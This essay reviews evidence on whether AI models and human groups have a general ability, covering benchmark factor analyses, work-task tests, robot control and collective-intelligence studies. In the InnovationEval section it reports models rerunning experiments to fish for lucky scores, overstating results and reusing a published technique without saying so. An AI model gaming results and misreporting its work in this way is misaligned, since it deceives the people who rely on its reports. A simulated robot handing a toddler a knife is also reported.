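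Release dates have a similar effect. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering many years tend to correlate more strongly, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Similarly, shoe size would correlate with vocabulary in a group of six-year-olds and adults, because both increase with age.

Larger models and longer training also tend to raise many scores at once. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the number of parameters had a correlation of 0.54 with the general factor, which is too weak for size alone to explain the factor. If size affects the tests only through the general factor, comparing models of equal size would lower the average correlation between tests from 0.73 to about 0.67. But the number of parameters is a crude measure of what goes into a model because it leaves out the amount and quality of training data, which Ilić and Gignac did not have for enough models.

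A larger network might score higher on all the tests because it is a better learner in general, or because it has more room for separate skills. Burnell and colleagues' results count against the simplest version of the first explanation. If models had only one ability, reasoning and language modelling should have improved or worsened together, but training models to follow instructions was associated with better reasoning and worse language modelling.

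Thomson raised the same difficulty about *g*, the human general factor, with his theory of small shared processes. Burnell and colleagues cite the more recent process overlap theory, which their co-author Andrew Conway developed with Kristof Kovacs. It holds that complex tasks need several abilities at once, so scores correlate when tasks use some of the same abilities. A similar explanation is plausible for language models, since answering a legal question and fixing a program both require the model to interpret the user's request.

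Psychologists' tests have practical value because they help to predict school results and job performance. Ho and colleagues provide a rough equivalent for models. Their capability estimates accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can usually complete. One widely used science benchmark accounted for 75 per cent. This supports the index as a summary, but it is weaker evidence that one ability produces both the capability estimates and the time horizons, because both rise with release date.

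The question should be easier to settle for machines than for people because researchers can run experiments on them. They can train models of several sizes on the same data, or train a copy of one model on a single subject and measure how its performance in other subjects changes. In the maths training experiments, one model improved in several other subjects while another got worse in most of them. A single ability that training raises or lowers would not produce this pattern.

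Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" rather than artificial general intelligence (AGI). Their tests covered a narrow range of tasks, none of them spatial, and a high score might reflect learned expertise more than intelligence. Gignac and a colleague had earlier proposed defining AGI as positive correlations among the abilities of AI systems, however weak or strong those abilities are. By that definition, a population of very weak models could show AGI, though most people use the term very differently.

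### How a strong factor can coexist with sharp weaknesses

The ADeLe Team considers it inconsistent to say that language models have only one to three underlying capabilities and also that they have a jagged profile. But the first claim comes from comparing models with one another, and the second from comparing a model with people. Both can be true, as with these four imaginary models:

| Model | Maths | Programming | Law | Recalling a story from last week |
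|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 30% | 25% | 1% |
| B | 40% | 50% | 45% | 2% |
| C | 60% | 70% | 65% | 3% |
| D | 80% | 90% | 85% | 4% |

Every pair of tests correlates perfectly, so one factor accounts for all the variance. Yet model D, which scores highest on every test, almost always fails a memory test that most people would find fairly easy. Correlations depend only on how far each model's score is from the test's average, not on whether that average is high or low.

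The ADeLe Team points out that an ability that nearly all models have, or nearly all lack, does not appear as a factor because it creates no differences between them. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory storage, so a factor analysis of similar models would miss this serious weakness. The Epoch Capabilities Index would miss it too, because its equation simply assigns a high difficulty to a benchmark that is hard for every model, even if it is trivial for people.

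A large sample can also hide a weakness that only one model has. If one model out of 500 does terribly at geometry, the correlation between geometry and the other tests hardly changes. The general factor therefore helps predict which of two models is better overall, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular model will fail at a particular task.

### Predicting success on new questions

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents ADeLe, a method for making such predictions. It rates each test question on 18 scales, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more for very high demand. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's beliefs, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it.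 GPT-4o rated the questions using written descriptions of each level. Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the agreed ratings of five people.

A model then answers the questions. Its ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions that don't place a higher demand on another scale. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of natural science. Adding harder questions would lower its average score but should leave this figure roughly unchanged. The figure also doesn't depend on other models' results, unlike a score from factor analysis or the Epoch index.

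The 18 abilities make up the model's profile, which researchers can compare with the demands of a new question. Suppose there were only four scales, and a model had abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 while a question had demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model would probably fail because the question requires a 4 in the second ability and the model has only a 2.

For their main predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical predictor for each model. They trained each predictor on the demand ratings, a rating of how easy each question was to guess, and the model's record of right and wrong answers. They tested the method on 15 models and 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. For comparison, they trained a small language model to predict success directly from the text of each question.

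The table gives the average accuracy of both methods, measured as the probability that the predictor assigns a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1.

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Text of the question |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Tasks left out of the training | 0.81 | 0.79 |
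| Whole benchmarks left out of the training | 0.75 | 0.69 |

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports about 88 per cent accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o perform on new tasks. The closest figure in Zhou and colleagues' 2025 paper is 0.88, which is for GPT-4o on familiar tasks and is not a percentage of correct predictions. The figure for GPT-4o falls to 0.83 on benchmarks left out of the predictor's training.

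These predictions are practically useful, and they also test generality. If a model's performance on each benchmark had separate causes, its scores on chemistry questions and law exams would barely help predict its score on questions about dates. The predictor does considerably better than guessing on unfamiliar benchmarks, so some of what determines a model's performance is shared across benchmarks.

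The accuracy falls, especially for reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, it fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues think this is mainly because their questions left gaps in the range of demands and too few were hard enough for the strongest models. Those models are now old, and the questions were all in text, so the results may not apply to agents of late 2026.

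The results also don't show that models have exactly 18 abilities. Some of the demands rise and fall together across the questions, and Zhou and colleagues predicted success nearly as well with only six scales. The ADeLe Team reports, though, that any single dimension predicts success much worse than several together. One number may be enough to rank most models, but predicting which questions a model will get right seems to require more than one.

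## Can everyday and paid work test versatility?

A high score on a battery of mental tests doesn't show that a system can do anything people want done. Other tests judge systems by results, such as a convincing conversation, a cup of coffee or a piece of work that a client would pay for. Scores can depend heavily on which work is chosen. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 85 per cent on one test of professional tasks and 6 per cent on another.

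### The early proposals

Alan Turing proposed the oldest of these tests in 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and has to decide which is which. Conversation suits a test of versatility because the interrogator can bring up almost any subject. Turing's sample questions included requests to write a sonnet, add two numbers and solve a chess problem. He expected that by about 2000 an average interrogator would be wrong at least 30 per cent of the time after five minutes of questioning.

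Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the Turing test with language models in 2025. Interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time when its instructions told it to act like a shy young person who used internet slang, but 36 per cent without those instructions. An instruction about style should not make a model more general. Many interrogators also relied on small talk, so in practice the test required much less range than Turing's questions would have.

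In 2005, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", which would measure progress towards human-level AI by the share of ordinary human jobs that machines could do acceptably. Nilsson saw that engineers might raise this share by building a separate system for each job, which would require no transfer. He argued instead for general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs. Nobody has tested AI on such a range of whole jobs, but several groups have tested it on parts of those jobs.

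Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, said in 2007 that he doubted a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Sam Adams and colleagues turned his remark into a test in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012). The robot must explain itself to a householder who knows nothing about robotics, find the kitchen and the supplies, make the coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions but gets no physical help. Making coffee is a narrow task that a robot could learn by rote in one kitchen. The test is hard because the robot has to apply what it knows about kitchens, machines and people in a house it has never seen. Nobody appears to have run the test in full.

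This was one of seven scenarios in the survey by Adams and colleagues. Others included learning a wide range of video games, working through a preschool's activities, learning from school lessons and understanding stories. Researchers have since tested AI heavily on reading and games, and much less on preschool-like activities. A system built for one scenario might be useless in another, so the scenarios would test versatility best if the same system had to attempt several.

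Ben Goertzel, one of the survey's co-authors, also wrote in 2012 that he would accept a robot as a human-level AGI once it could enrol at a university, take classes as people do and get a degree. No robot appears to have done this. Language models pass many university exams, but a degree also involves laboratory work, group projects and courses that build on earlier ones. It requires the student to keep learning for years, and GPT-5 scored zero on remembering anything for two days without outside tools.

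### Tasks from 44 occupations

OpenAI's GDPval, named after gross domestic product, is a partial version of the employment test. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) introduced it as a way to track how models do on economically valuable work. According to Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026), OpenAI started with the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP and picked 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on computers. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all, and 220 of them are public.

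One task is to prepare a price quote for a customer of a medical equipment manufacturer, which requires using a spreadsheet of prices and finding international standards online. Another is to combine two field investigators' reports on an insurance claim into one. The average task takes a professional about seven hours. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and choose the better one or call a tie.

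The headline score is the share of wins and ties, so the human level is below 100 per cent. In February 2026 the best model, GPT-5.2 Pro, had 60 per cent wins and 14 per cent ties, for a score of 74. A second professional, exactly as good as the first and doing the same tasks with the same share of ties, would win half of the remaining 86 per cent and score 57. By this measure GPT-5.2 Pro was already ahead of the professionals. Brand and Burnham add that little is known about how the graders decide, and that they may be judging superficial features instead of thinking like a paying customer.

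The latest official scores seem to be those in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, which gives 84.9 per cent for GPT-5.5, 80.3 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version, in which an AI judge compares the models' work with one another's. This can rank models but can't show how they compare with people. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists that version as an additional test, outside the firm's main index.

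### Complete freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI systems on projects that clients had already paid freelancers to do. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the collection has 240 projects in 23 fields, representing over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000. Each system gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators judge whether its work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

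One client wanted an existing engagement ring redrawn with a different cut of stone, as a 3D model and as realistic pictures in two colours of gold. Another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, timed to a recorded voice.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Experts wrote them for the test | Clients had paid for them |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
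| Usual output | Text and office documents | 3D models, video, audio and design |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |
| Best published score | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |

*Remote Labor Index*, the paper that introduced the index, reported a top score of 2.5 per cent in October 2025. The newer scores come from the July 2026 update in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Neither test seems to have an official score for the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably score higher. A second freelancer as good as the first should score only a little over 50 per cent on the index, so 15.8 per cent is closer to the human level than it looks.

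### Why the scores differ so much

Both tests count work that is at least as good as a professional's, so the gap doesn't come from the scoring rule. The kind of work probably explains most of it. The index's designers needed projects whose results evaluators could judge by looking or listening, which skewed the selection towards multimedia. Brand and Burnham note that models are generally weaker at multimedia than at text.

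The projects in the index also take people four times as long, which might seem to be the obvious explanation. Within the index, however, models did no worse on longer projects. The Center for AI Safety found that their success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as human working time increased. Models finished some digital art and programming in minutes that would take a person hours, but could not transcribe music or try out a real-time game, which a skilled person does fairly quickly. Time horizons, which describe a model by the length of task it can complete, therefore fit this work poorly. APEX-Agents, a test of tasks in banking, consulting and law, points the same way. Its tasks take experts only two hours on average, yet the best score in February was 30 per cent, far below the best on GDPval. (Its designers had made the tasks harder for models on purpose and surrounded them with irrelevant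 files.)

Better tools and more time also explain part of the rise from 2.5 to 15.8 per cent. In the first round of testing, models had one hour per project and little relevant software, and programs such as Photoshop did not run on the system provided. By July, each model had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a powerful graphics processor when it needed one. A second agent criticised its work and sent it back for revision. The model still matters a lot, since the three models tested in July had similar setups but scored from 6.3 to 15.8 per cent. Fable 5 did have a larger budget than the others, $150 per project against $50, but the Center for AI Safety set the higher limit because Fable 5 costs more to run.

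Close inspection also lowers scores. For a bathroom design, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen, which an evaluator could discover only by opening the 3D file. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace its human evaluators and adjusted it to match their verdicts on older models. The judge accepted far too many projects from newer models, including 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's, when people accepted 6.3 per cent. It ranked the models well, but it had the same trouble operating professional software as they did.

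Both tests are more clearly defined than most jobs, because the system receives complete instructions, works alone and hands in one result, without asking the client questions or receiving feedback. Epoch AI has tried to get closer to a real workplace by testing models on tasks its own staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects, for which the models have to gather the context themselves. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best two models scored 65 per cent on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) then tested six models in November, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The six included the two leading models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so even leading a general scale did not mean a model could do this work unaided.

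### Language models in control of robots

Controlling a robot is well outside language models' usual work. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tests them on ten household and light industrial tasks, using a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each task, the model gets five practice episodes and keeps only the notes and code it writes. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting, layouts and details.

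GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Half of Astra's successes came from three tasks it never failed: playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher in 90 episodes.

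One task, which is part of the coffee test, requires the robot to pour at least 150 ml of water from a kettle through a coffee dripper without spilling more than 5 per cent. The rooms are unfamiliar, but the model has been given the goal and trained on the same task. The robot doesn't have to get permission to enter a house, search for the coffee or ask how anyone likes it.

These successes depend on the connection between the model and the robot. In Anthropic's experiments, models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but completed real tasks when they supervised a controller that could already move the robot. Memory also mattered in RoboColiseum, another simulated test, according to *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. One system put a block into a box in all four layouts tried when it had a record of its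 earlier actions, but in only two without the record, because it kept repeating a failed movement.

The same test showed that a model can have knowledge it doesn't use. One model recognised a cooking pot but grasped it awkwardly. When the testers told it to grip the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands. Gick and Holyoak's volunteers behaved similarly when they solved the tumour problem only after a hint to use the story they had just read.

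All four language models in RoboColiseum, which ran in October, were worse than a dedicated robot system at handling objects in general, but better at following instructions and understanding space. A month later, the evaluation company Playground reported in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) that language models ranked first and second in its index of robot control, ahead of every dedicated system. The two results don't conflict, because the index covers different tests and newer models. Models trained mainly on text and images have clearly learned something that helps them operate machines, although their developers may also have trained them on robot tasks.

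Good behaviour seems to transfer less well than skill. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written scenarios and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written scenarios. When controlling the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers chose situations likely to expose failures, so this rate does not estimate how often it would happen in a home.

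### Inventing a training method

Research is also paid work, and it requires a new idea, which the other tests mostly don't. Epoch AI's InnovationEval checks whether a model can invent a machine learning technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the published technique lets a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the paper describing it. Each model's task was to beat a strong existing method, with 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors and no internet access.

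Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gain, apparently by adapting older methods, or 35 per cent if its slower training isn't counted against it. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments to get a better number by chance, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Both models' reports overstated their results.

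By the time Owen and Bye finished, newer models were available whose training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published technique, without saying so. Its score is therefore contaminated and provides little evidence about its ability to invent. Implementing the technique was also difficult. Even with this advantage, Astra did not fully match the original, and Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild the technique but gave up.

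The comparison with humans is demanding because Epoch AI chose a technique that had already succeeded. Many researchers with the same computing budget would also have failed to match it. The test covers only one invention so far. A July study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used a different design and reached a similar result. Agents spent six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the original authors graded the work. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions.

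### Preparation, access and the choice of jobs

OpenAI defended GDPval in a post arguing that the clearest way to understand AI's potential is to look at what models can already do (quoted in Tangermann, *OpenAI Releases List of Work Tasks It Says ChatGPT Can Already Replace*). This is a strong argument if the aim is to know which tasks an employer could hand over to AI. Testing work directly also avoids a difficulty with ability tests, which is the need to show that a memory or reasoning score predicts useful work.

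The scores are harder to interpret as evidence of generality. Chollet's objection to known lists of tasks applies to GDPval, whose 44 occupations are public, so a high score is little evidence of how a model would do in another occupation. Hong and colleagues compare the problem to preparing a school student specifically for the SAT, the American university entrance exam. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, for example, the designer of a set of household challenges says that robots mastered tasks such as spreading peanut butter much sooner than he expected. They did so because people had guided them through each task hundreds of times.

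Failure is also ambiguous, because a model without suitable design software will fail at a design job, as a person would, whether or not it could have learned to do it. Testers can address this by giving the system the equipment a worker would have, as the Center for AI Safety now tries to do, and by testing the same model with several setups. If its score changes a great deal between setups, the original failure was partly due to a lack of tools.

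Critics also disagree about which jobs to include. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, call it a mistake to choose them by their share of GDP. They expect AI revenue to be concentrated in a few fields, so their test covers 11, including chip design, biology and law, and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12 per cent when it was released in November. Their selection may be better for tracking the strongest models' commercial value, but GDPval's wider spread is better suited to measuring versatility. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* objects that most tests of AI research contain only narrow tasks with easily checked results, unlike much actual research.

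The broadest evidence comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), which collected over 60,000 judgements by experienced workers on more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's list of occupational tasks. AI had improved gradually across most of these tasks rather than sharply in a few. We would expect this pattern if AI were becoming more versatile, at least in written work, since the study included only tasks that a language model could attempt in text. The results don't show whether the improvement came from a shared ability or from training on many occupations at once.

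A test closer to Nilsson's original idea could separate the two. Testers would keep some occupations secret, give the system the same manuals, software and few weeks of supervision as a new employee, and measure how quickly its work became acceptable. They would also need to compare it with human trainees and choose occupations unusual enough that the system's training text had not covered them.

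## Do human groups have a general ability of their own?

A team might be versatile in a way that its members are not. Until about 2010, most researchers doubted this because they thought a group's ability depended on the situation, so that a team good at writing intelligence reports might be poor at drafting a strategy. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) challenged this view by giving groups something like an IQ test. They found a general factor in the scores, now called the c factor, and reported that it was only weakly related to the members' intelligence. Other researchers have since disputed both findings.

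### The first experiments

Woolley and colleagues tested 699 people in 192 groups. In the first study, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. They brainstormed, solved visual pattern puzzles, made a moral judgement, planned a shopping trip and typed a text together. Each member also took an intelligence test alone.

The tasks came from all four parts of Joseph McGrath's 1984 scheme, which sorts group tasks by how members have to work together, not by subject. Woolley's *Assessing collective intelligence in human groups* explains the four types with examples from a later version of the test.

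| Type | What the group has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generate | Produce many different ideas | Brainstorming, scored for the number and rarity of the ideas |
| Choose | Settle on the right or best answer | Unscrambling a word or filling in a Sudoku grid |
| Negotiate | Resolve conflicting interests | A game in which each member picks a number without talking to the others |
| Execute | Coordinate actions quickly and accurately | Retyping a text in a shared document without typing over one another |

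In the number game, each member's score depends on their own choice and the lowest choice in the group. Everyone does best if they all pick 5, but a member who picks 5 loses points if someone else picks 1.

Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. In the first study, the correlations between tasks ranged from 0.12 to 0.50, with an average of 0.28. The first component accounted for 43 per cent of the variance and the second for 18 per cent. The 43 per cent figure adds little to the average correlation, because with five tasks and that average, the first component must account for at least 42 per cent. It is still well above the roughly 28 per cent that Woolley and colleagues calculated a component needed to stand out from random data. In the second study, with 152 groups of two to five people, the two components accounted for a similar 44 and 20 per cent. The first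 factor, which excludes variance specific to each task, accounted for 31 per cent in the first study and 35 per cent in the second.

In the first study, groups also played checkers against a computer at the end of the session as a criterion task. A group's c score correlated 0.52 with its checkers result, compared with 0.18 for its members' average intelligence. No single task in the battery correlated above 0.44 with checkers, so combining the tasks helped. The details of the factor analysis mattered much less, since the published correlations imply that adding up the five scores, after putting them on a common scale, would have predicted the result about equally well (0.54).

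The criterion task in the second study was an architectural design problem. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* reports a weaker correlation with c for this task, at 0.28. Among 63 people who did the problem alone, intelligence correlated with performance at 0.33. In groups, the correlation between members' average intelligence and group performance was 0.18, which was not statistically significant.

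Across both studies, c had a correlation of only 0.15 with the members' average intelligence and 0.19 with that of the most intelligent member. Group cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict it either. Three other things did:

- Groups scored higher if their members were more socially sensitive (0.26). The measure was a test called Reading the Mind in the Eyes, in which people judge what someone is thinking or feeling from a picture of the eyes.
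- Groups scored lower if a few people did most of the talking (−0.41). Some of the groups wore badges that recorded who spoke.
- Groups with a higher proportion of women scored higher (0.23), largely because women did better on the eyes test.

These correlations are modest and don't establish causes. Taking turns may help a group think, but a group that is doing well may also find it easier to let everyone speak.

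### Evidence from 22 studies

In *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), Woolley's team combined its own experiments, 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. The team found strong support for a single general factor, which also predicted performance on tasks outside the battery. The average correlation between tasks was 0.27 and the factor accounted for an average of 44 per cent of the variance, almost the same as in 2010.

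With so many groups, the pattern is very unlikely to be a fluke, but the evidence is less independent than the number of studies suggests. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) point out in *High-performing teams* that all 22 studies came from the same research team and used its online test battery, and that only about half had been published. The analysis left out other researchers' studies, most of which reached different conclusions.

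Riedl and colleagues also found that the way a group collaborated was the strongest predictor of c, followed by the members' individual skill and then the composition of the group. In this research, collaboration covers how much effort the members make, how they organise the work, and whether each member's share of it matches their skills, as when the fastest typist does most of the typing.

This ranking may exaggerate the importance of collaboration, because the researchers measure collaboration from the online platform's records of what members do during the test. A group that puts more effort into typing will usually type more, which directly raises its score. Social sensitivity and other factors measured before the group starts work don't have this advantage.

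In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) reanalysed the same 22 studies to look for narrower abilities within the general one. A hierarchy that included collective memory, attention and reasoning fitted the data better than the alternatives they tried. It fitted especially well in groups whose members had had time to get used to working together. Psychologists revised *g* in a similar way, keeping the general factor but adding broad abilities below it. The new model still needs testing on data from another team.

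*Clarifying the Structure of Collective Intelligence*, which pooled 13 studies of 745 teams, proposes that collective intelligence has a more complex structure than a single factor. Rowe and colleagues describe a review by Graf-Drasch and others that found a general factor only for well-structured tasks, such as logic puzzles and numerical reasoning. Planning, creative work and conflicts of interest seemed to need several separate abilities. If so, c applies to a much narrower range of tasks than McGrath's scheme covers.

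### Do the tasks have enough in common?

Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six samples from four studies and concluded that a general factor could not explain much of the variation across a wide range of group tasks, because too many of the correlations between tasks were low or negative. They also argued that the members' effort and abilities could produce correlations even if groups have no general ability of their own. For example, if some groups include a person who doesn't try, those groups will do worse on every task, and this alone will make the scores correlate.

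In *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied that Credé and Howardson had misinterpreted the evidence on how strongly the tasks relate to the factor. They also said the data did not support the argument about effort and ability, but agreed that the tests needed to improve.

*g versus c*, a later review by Rowe and two colleagues (2021), mostly supports the reply on the first point. It examined 171 correlations between group tasks in 12 samples and found that 163 were positive, although most were below 0.30. The general factor accounted for about 30 per cent of the variance in a typical task, while some statisticians recommend at least 50 per cent. But the general factor also accounted for 30 per cent in an ordinary IQ test that 85 people took, so applying that threshold strictly would count against *g* as well.

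The point about effort is harder to dismiss. The review notes that most studies did not control for how much each member took part, so a group's c score may mainly reflect the work of one or two people. If the same people also do most of the work on the criterion task, c will predict the group's result on that task even though the other members contributed little to either.

The clearest failure to find the factor came from Barlow and Dennis (2016), who tested groups that communicated only by text. Their summary for a general audience, LSE's *Do groups of smart people perform better*, describes 86 groups of three to five people who used Gmail's chat software for four tasks: brainstorming, choosing among alternatives, negotiating, and a task that combined all three. The average correlation between tasks was −0.05, and no general factor appeared in any combination of three or more tasks.

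Barlow and Dennis concluded that the original c factor reflected skill at working face to face. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, by Woolley's team, reports an experiment that conflicts with this explanation. Some groups met in person and others communicated only by text. The first factor accounted for 49 per cent of the variance in the face-to-face groups and 41 per cent in the text-only groups, so text communication doesn't always remove the factor. The eyes test predicted c about equally well in both, even though members of the online groups could not see one another's faces.

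The choice of tasks may explain the difference. *g versus c* criticises Barlow and Dennis's tasks because nobody had shown they were reliable measures of intelligence. But Barlow and Dennis had first given the same four tasks to 91 people working alone. A general factor appeared in those scores and correlated at 0.32 with a standard intelligence test. The tasks could apparently detect a general ability in individuals, so their failure to detect one in groups is evidence against a c factor that applies to all kinds of work.

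The replication record is also worrying. Of the 19 samples in *g versus c*, only seven came from researchers independent of Woolley and her co-authors. By the end of 2019, when the review stopped collecting studies, every independent attempt to reproduce the c factor had failed at least partly, while every attempt by her team had succeeded. Differences between the test batteries, rather than bias, could explain this.

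### Are smart groups just groups of smart people?

Bates and Gupta (2017), in *Smart groups of smart people*, also found a general factor in group scores, but attributed it to the members' own IQ. In three studies with 312 people, individual IQ accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups and, in their statistical model, all of the underlying group factor. The number of women and the evenness of turn-taking had no effect. Scores on the eyes test correlated with individual IQ but did not affect the group factor.

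If members' IQ explains 80 per cent of the variance, the correlation is about 0.9, compared with 0.15 in Woolley and colleagues' data. The kind of test may explain part of this difference. Bates and Gupta gave their groups tasks that resemble ordinary IQ tests, such as pattern puzzles and finding missing letters. Similarly, in Rowe and colleagues' experiment, members' average IQ had a correlation of 0.69 with the group's score on pattern puzzles, but only 0.24 with its total score on a wider set of tasks.

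The kind of test can't be the whole explanation. In Woolley and colleagues' first study, the individual test and one of the group tasks both consisted of pattern puzzles, yet the correlation between them was only 0.19. Pooled results don't resolve the conflict either. Across five samples with 345 groups, *g versus c* reports an average correlation of 0.19 between members' IQ and c. The average was 0.10 in the studies by Woolley's team and 0.32 in the independent ones, which is still far lower than Bates and Gupta found.

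A group could have some ability beyond that of its members, because its performance also depends on how they deal with disagreement. Suppose that three people can each solve 60 per cent of a set of puzzles, and that one person's success doesn't make another's more likely. If they always go with the majority, they will get about 65 per cent right. If whoever has the right answer can always convince the others, they will get about 94 per cent right.

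A group can also outscore its members without interacting. *g versus c* describes a 2012 study by Michal Kosinski and others, who gave people a pattern test individually and then put their answers into random, imaginary groups. The participants had an average IQ of 122, but the most common answers in groups of 12 earned a score equivalent to an IQ of 145. A high group score is therefore not enough to show that a group works well together, and should be compared with the score from combining the same people's separate answers.

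Rowe and colleagues suggest giving individuals and groups parallel versions of the same tests. Researchers could then estimate how far members' abilities explain each group's score, and whether the part they don't explain is consistent across tasks. Such consistency would be much better evidence of a general group ability than a low correlation between two different tests.

This proposal reflects a disagreement about what a group test should cover. Rowe and colleagues object that McGrath's scheme comes from research on organisations, not on intelligence, and that people could do most of the tasks alone. In response, Woolley's chapter argues that a group battery needs variety in how people collaborate more than variety in content. This aim is reasonable, but some of the tasks don't serve it well. According to the chapter, groups brainstorm best when their members work fairly independently,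 and the score is then close to a sum of individual efforts.

### How well c predicts other work

*g versus c* combined the results for criterion tasks. Performance had an average correlation of 0.26 with c across 857 groups (95 per cent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.40) and 0.06 with the members' average IQ across 366 groups. At first sight, c is clearly the better predictor.

The comparison has several weaknesses. Three earlier reviews, which covered a much wider range of studies, give an average correlation of 0.28 between members' IQ and group performance, slightly higher than the 0.26 for c. All but one of the samples behind the 0.26 came from Woolley's team, and their results varied far more than chance would explain. Most of the criterion tasks were also artificial laboratory exercises. Only about a fifth of all the samples in the review were large enough to detect a correlation of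 this size reliably.

A correlation of 0.26 also means that c accounts for about 7 per cent of the variance in later performance. A 2008 review of 138 studies by Jeffery LePine and colleagues found a similar correlation without using an intelligence test. It combined measures of how well teams work together into one factor, which had a correlation of 0.27 with team performance. The c factor and this teamwork factor might be largely the same.

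In 2016, Rowe and colleagues tested 85 Australian university students in 29 groups. The battery had two vocabulary tests, pattern puzzles, brainstorming, and questions about a short film. Two factors fitted the scores better than one. The vocabulary tests made up a crystallised factor and the other three tasks a fluid one, as in Cattell's theory of individual intelligence.

Neither model fitted well, however, and the scores were much like those from 2010. The five tests had an average correlation of 0.26, so the first component must account for at least 41 per cent of the variance. Similar data can evidently support either one factor or two, and 29 groups are too few to decide between them.

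The criterion task was to imagine being stranded on the moon and rank 15 items by how useful they would be for survival. Total group scores correlated only 0.11 with the results. Rowe and colleagues had chosen the number of groups to detect a correlation as high as the 0.52 from the checkers game. A study of this size would miss a true correlation of 0.26 about three times in four, so the result is evidence against a strong effect but hardly any evidence against a modest one.

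Real coursework gave a more positive result. Thirty of the students received shared marks for group assignments in their university courses, and these marks correlated at 0.47 with the scores of their experimental groups. The marks correlated almost as highly with the students' own IQ, at 0.40. The sample is too small to show that the group test adds anything to an individual IQ test.

Rowe and colleagues also reported no significant link between group scores and any of the three social predictors from 2010. The table compares the correlations.

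| Predictor | Woolley and colleagues (c score) | Rowe and colleagues (total score) |
|---|---|---|
| Average social sensitivity | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Uneven turn-taking | −0.41 | 0.19 |
| Proportion of women | 0.23 | −0.17 |
| Average member intelligence | 0.15 | 0.24 |

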